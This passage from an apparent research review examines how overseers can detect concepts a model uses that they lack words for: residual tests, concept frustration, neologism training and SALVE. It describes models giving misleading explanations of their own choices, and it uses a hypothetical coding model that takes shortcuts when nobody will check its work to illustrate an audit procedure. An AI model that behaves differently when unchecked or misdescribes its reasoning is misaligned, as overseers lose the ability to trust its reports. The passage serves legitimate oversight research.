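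Shared training data is another possible source. It wasn't enough for feature descriptions, where Llama-3.1-70B had the same training regimen as the subject but did worse than Qwen when it started from a random conversion. It remains possible for untrained explanations, because Mayne and colleagues took their outsiders only from other model families, which differed from the subject in training data and design as well as in access to its computations. Explanations from a model closely related to the subject would help separate these causes.

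The training labels limit what a self-description can reveal. The feature explainers learned from Neuronpedia's automatic labels, so an explainer that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score and attributed about 44% of the low scores to poor original labels. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its label mentioned technical terms for computational processes. The trained explainer corrected this to phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts, which is also a familiar concept.

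The other tasks give a model even less room to describe its own distinctions. A model can correctly predict whether its answer would change from A to B without saying what distinction produced the change. The same limit applies when experimenters add a pattern to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything unusual. Barez and colleagues regard successes in this test as the most direct evidence for privileged access, but the experimenters choose beforehand which concept the pattern represents. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models*, the pattern represented writing in capital letters.

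When a model is free to choose its own words, it may choose a familiar principle that doesn't fit its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. One pair of answers could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma. Between 5 and 15% of the explanations in the study led all five predictors to the wrong answer, so an overseer who adopted a model's own words as concepts would sometimes still have concepts that don't fit the model's behaviour.

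## Methods for finding distinctions the overseer has no word for

A model's description of itself in familiar words may be wrong, so some researchers look for signs of a missing distinction before trying to name it. The simplest sign is behaviour that the overseer's concepts don't predict.

### The residual test

The residual test compares two predictors of the subject's behaviour, one that uses only the overseer's labels for each input, such as whether a request is harmful and whether it is polite, and one that uses the subject's activations. If the activations give better predictions on new inputs, and the gap remains after retraining and on other samples, the activations probably contain relevant information that the labels leave out.

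Parisini and colleagues made this kind of comparison in simulated data with 50 concepts, of which 10 to 40 were known. When the unknown concepts were unrelated to the known ones, a small neural network predicted a yes-or-no outcome from the activations with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for a model restricted to the known concepts.

They also derived the best accuracy that a predictor with only the known concepts could achieve in such data:

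accuracy = ½ + (1/π) · arctan √(K / (U + N))

The outcome is "yes" when a hidden score is above zero. K is the part of the score's variance that the known concepts can predict, U is the part that comes from unknown concepts and can't be predicted from the known ones, and N is the part that comes from random noise.

Accuracy depends only on the sum of U and N, so low accuracy alone doesn't show whether the cause is a missing concept or noise. With K = 1, accuracy is 75% whether U = 1 and N = 0 or U = 0 and N = 1. A predictor with every concept would reach 100% in the first case but stay at 75% in the second. The activations are used to make this comparison.

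A gap can also appear when no concept is missing. Suppose the subject refuses a request only when two known concepts agree. As with the diamond translator, a weighted sum of the two labels can't express that rule, but a neural network trained on the activations can learn it. Errors in the labels can also produce a gap. If annotators misjudge politeness on one input in ten, the activations may predict better than the labels do simply because they contain a more accurate measure of politeness.

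Giving both predictors the same flexibility removes the problem with weighted sums, but it can hide a mismatch. In Othello, for example, a flexible predictor could work out "mine" and "yours" from the disc colours and whose turn it is, and the gap would disappear. The test is therefore worth running with both a simple and a flexible predictor. A gap that appears only with the simple predictor suggests a new combination of known concepts.

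Parisini and colleagues predicted labels attached to the data, not the behaviour of the model that supplied the activations. An auditor would have to predict the behaviour of the model being audited.

### Contradictions among known concepts

A gap doesn't indicate where to look for the missing concept. Parisini and colleagues detect a kind of contradiction called concept frustration, which gives a more specific clue. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles. The concept of depth would explain this, but the traveller doesn't have it.

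The method compares directions for the known concepts with directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), according to how they affect a prediction. Let p be the predicted probability of "yes" for an activation, and let g be the gradient of the predictor's score, which gives the effect of a small move in any direction. For two directions u and v,

⟨u, v⟩ = average of p(1 − p)(g·u)(g·v)

similarity(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / √(⟨u, u⟩ · ⟨v, v⟩)

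The average covers borderline cases, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Two directions have positive similarity if moving along them tends to change the prediction the same way.

An SAE direction D *frustrates* a pair of known concepts A and B if similarity(A, D) × similarity(B, D) has a different sign from similarity(A, B). The pair's score is the largest absolute value of that product among the directions that frustrate the pair, or zero if none do.

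Suppose A and B have a similarity of −0.2, and D has a similarity of 0.7 with A and 0.5 with B. The product of D's two similarities is +0.35, which suggests that A and B should have a positive similarity, but theirs is negative. The frustration score is 0.35.

These similarities behave like cosines, so they limit one another. If A and B had a similarity of −0.6, no D could have similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 with them, because the angle between A and B (127°) would exceed the sum of their angles with D (46° and 60°). In general, a pair with similarity s can't score above (1 − |s|)/2, which is 0.2 when s is −0.6. The method can therefore give only a low score to a contradiction between nearly opposite concepts.

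It also needs a nonlinear predictor. If g always points the same way, as it does when the score is a weighted sum of the activations, every similarity is 1 or −1 and the signs never conflict.

### Flat Earth, headlines and gulls

Parisini and colleagues simulated a flat and a round Earth 50 times each. The task was to predict whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance of one point, using the distances from the two poles as known concepts. The frustration score averaged 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one (p = 0.0054). With ordinary cosines, which don't depend on the task, the difference was not significant (p = 0.118).

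The flat Earth scored 0.126 even though depth there has no relation to the known distances. Each pair's score comes from the worst conflict among 60 SAE directions, so some conflict is likely by chance. An auditor would need a baseline before treating a score as a discovery.

The round-Earth data also don't fully fit this explanation. The two distances are exact opposites at any one depth, but they have a weak positive correlation overall, about 0.14, when locations are drawn evenly from all depths, as they were in the simulation. The higher score may reflect some other property of the round geometry.

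In the simulations with 50 concepts, average frustration was 0.037 when the unknown concepts opposed the relations among the known ones, 0.028 when they reinforced them and 0.016 when they were independent. Independent concepts left an accuracy gap of 15 points despite producing the lowest frustration, so measuring frustration would miss many concepts that the residual test could detect. The outcome in these simulations depends on a weighted sum, so an ideal predictor would show no frustration, and the measured scores must come partly from imperfections in the trained network.

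The two tests on real data each left out a concept and then restored it. The test on sarcasm in news headlines used positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and left out the intensity of sentiment. The test on photographs of gulls and terns used white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and left out a solid wing pattern.

| Task | Frustration without the third concept | With it | Accuracy without it | With it |
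|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

The drop in frustration was barely significant for each task (p = 0.0488), and the gain in accuracy was not significant for either. Each comparison used ten overlapping splits of one dataset, so the evidence is weaker than ten independent experiments would provide. The researchers had also chosen triples of concepts whose correlations conflicted. The method responded to a missing concept that people had already named, but it has not yet found an unnamed one.

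### Teaching the model a new word

A candidate distinction still needs a description. Hewitt and colleagues argue in a position paper that a short new word, or *neologism*, is easier to use than a long description and easier to combine with other words, as "house" combines with "boat" in "houseboat". They grant that existing language may be able to describe any concept if the description can be long enough. They trained one neologism to stand for a model's own concept of a good response.

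Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in more depth in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added one token to Gemma-3-4B and trained only that token's embedding.

Each training prompt ended with a request such as "Give me a ⟨new word⟩ answer", followed by a response y⁺ that showed the intended behaviour. A second response, y⁻, showed the model's usual behaviour. If Δ(y) is the change in the log-probability of a response since the start of training, the loss is

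L = −log σ(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)]) − log σ(βΔ(y⁺))

where β is a constant. The first term favours y⁺ over y⁻, and the second stops y⁺ from becoming less likely in absolute terms.

The researchers then asked the model for synonyms of the new word and asked it open questions, such as what kinds of response the word describes. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers to the open questions into an instruction. In *plug-in evaluation*, the researchers replaced the new word with a synonym or the instruction and checked whether the behaviour remained. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each replacement closed.

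| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The best synonym has an advantage because the researchers picked it after seeing the results. The first synonym the model gave closed only 25% of the gap on average.

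Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they affect models in a way people wouldn't expect. A description can therefore pass the test and still mislead a human reader, much as a private code between a verbaliser and its reconstructor could.

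Plug-in evaluation also checks only the score the researchers chose. The long description for wrong answers told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, among other things. Such replies are wrong, but they don't necessarily resemble the wrong answers in the training examples. The 127% figure shows that the description strongly affected the score, but it doesn't show that the description captured the same concept.

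All seven behaviours have ordinary names. A later experiment in the same study came closer to a machine's own distinction by training a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. This is evidence that a word can control something hard to describe, but an overseer could use the word this way without knowing what the responses have in common.

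### Control, recognition and description

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry repeated the method with Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). A new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for ordinary English instructions. A new word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for instructions. A new word therefore has no clear advantage when a good description already exists.

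When Park and colleagues used the new word to ask the model what child-friendly answers were, it sometimes produced made-up terms such as "Poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts at the new word itself, which the model had never learned to write. An auditor could easily mistake this kind of error for an unfamiliar concept.

A word that changes a model's behaviour may still not work as a name for a trait. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, needed words for harmful traits, and tested whether a model could recognise the trait in new examples and compare two examples consistently. Words trained only with requests like "Give me a ⟨new word⟩ answer" failed these tests in 11 of 12 set-ups. Words trained instead with requests to name, recognise and compare examples passed in 17 of 18 runs.

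Even models that recognised a concept well could describe it badly. Africa and Holmes trained three larger models to use a word for reckless sports advice, and all three recognised and compared examples with at least 93% accuracy. They then asked each model 90 times to give the word's meaning in one word. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though "risky" and "careless" also appeared. Gemma's was "understand" and OLMo's was "entity".

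OLMo gave similar answers for an untrained token with the same embedding as "thing", which had been the starting point for training. Without that comparison, an auditor might have looked for a hidden meaning in "entity". Answering in one word is hard, and OLMo might have done better with longer answers.

### Descriptions of patterns that readers can't see

The examples used to train a word can contain a distinction that people miss. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For instance, a model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers may start to prefer cats.

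Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recover such traits by searching for the instruction that best explains the data. If p* is the distribution of responses under the original instruction and pₛ is the distribution under another instruction s, the average loss is

H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ pₛ)

The first term doesn't depend on s, and the second is zero only when the distributions match. With enough data, no instruction can fit better than the original.

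SALVE first trains 128 embeddings in place of an instruction, leaving the model unchanged. It then prompts the model to repeat its instructions in words. Since the answers are unreliable, SALVE samples them one sentence at a time, tries each partial answer as a real instruction, and extends those that make the data most probable.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on number sequences for each of four animals. In 18 of the 20 runs, the recovered instruction named the right animal. The recovered instructions closed about 76% of the gap in loss between no instruction and the original one. Seven other text-search methods never named the animal, though some found gibberish that also fitted the data better than no instruction did.

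This goes further than plug-in evaluation because the researchers didn't have to choose a score for the behaviour in advance. But the result describes the data, and a model trained on that data may not have learned the trait. For example, SALVE recovered the animals even from sequences that barely changed the preferences of the Llama models trained on them.

It also worked on preference data selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment, though not in every run. With randomly selected data, which serves as a control, it nearly always returned a generic instruction. Some successful descriptions contained invented details, such as a judgmental attitude towards carbohydrates in an instruction about flattery. The main datasets were all designed to have a hidden effect, and the traits had familiar names.

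### A procedure for an auditor

These methods can be combined into a four-step procedure. The Othello studies come closest to it, but the researchers guessed the new concept and had a program that could label it.

Suppose an overseer wants to know when a coding model takes shortcuts, and has labelled each task by whether it mentions a grader, a user or a developer. The overseer doesn't know that the model distinguishes tasks whose results someone will check from tasks whose results nobody will check.

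**1. Finding a candidate without using labels.** A flexible predictor identifies the shortcuts with 70% accuracy from the overseer's labels and 85% from the activations. The auditor looks for SAE features that account for the difference, perhaps starting with those that explainers describe in contradictory ways. This requires access to activations, a set of candidate directions and a record of the model's behaviour on thousands of tasks. It will miss distinctions that rarely affect shortcuts or that the candidate directions don't capture.

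The auditor's settings also determine how fine-grained the candidates are. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a catalogue of concepts without labels, and merges two concepts if they share at least 90% of the distinct tokens found across both. Two concepts of 20 tokens each would merge if they had 19 in common, but not if they had 18. A lower threshold would give fewer, broader concepts.

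The choice of method can reintroduce human concepts. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) scores lists of discovered concepts against either the source passage or human-annotated concepts. An auditor who picked the method that best matched human annotations might reject the one that was best at finding unnamed distinctions.

**2. Testing whether the subject uses the distinction.** The auditor strengthens and suppresses the candidate feature and measures how often the subject takes shortcuts. Testing 200 tasks ten times each with the feature strengthened, suppressed and unchanged takes 6,000 runs. The auditor also needs runs with random directions of the same size, to check that the effect is specific to this feature. A null result is only weak evidence that the subject doesn't use the distinction, so this step may discard one that it does use.

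**3. Compare it with the current description.** The feature has no name yet, so the auditor uses its activity as the label. If "mentions a grader" agrees with the feature on 95% of ordinary tasks, the auditor must check about 4,000 tasks to find 200 where they differ. Those might include a task with a grader who never opens the file, or one that a colleague will review. If the feature still predicts shortcuts on these tasks and the description doesn't, the auditor has evidence of a mismatch.

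Finding or writing these tasks is likely to take the most human work. As with paired edits for judges, the auditor shouldn't discard pairs just because people see no difference between them. The step will miss a mismatch if the description and the feature agree on every task the auditor can find or think of.

**4. Naming and retesting the feature.** The auditor collects tasks on which the feature is strong or weak and uses a trained word or a search like SALVE's to propose descriptions. Training a word takes little compute. Park and colleagues adjusted 4,096 numbers, and each pass through the data took about 50 minutes on one GPU. SALVE's default search tries 768 partial instructions on 256 examples each, for a total of nearly 200,000 evaluations.

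Each description then has to predict the feature on new tasks. The auditor should compare "someone will check the result" with close alternatives, such as "the task mentions tests", and with a rule that ignores the description. The auditor could then add the new concept to the overseer's labels and repeat the residual test to see how much of the 15-point gap it explains. If the accuracy from labels rose only from 70% to 74%, the labels would still not account for 11 points of the gap.

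The auditor may not find a description that passes for every distinction. They can still monitor the feature under an arbitrary label and define it by a set of examples, as long as nobody replaces the label with a familiar word that fits most of the examples but not all.

Before relying on these methods, an auditor could plant unfamiliar distinctions in test models, as researchers have done with invented facts, and have colleagues who don't know what was planted use the methods to look for them. The share of distinctions the colleagues failed to find would measure the methods' miss rate, at least for distinctions of the planted kind.
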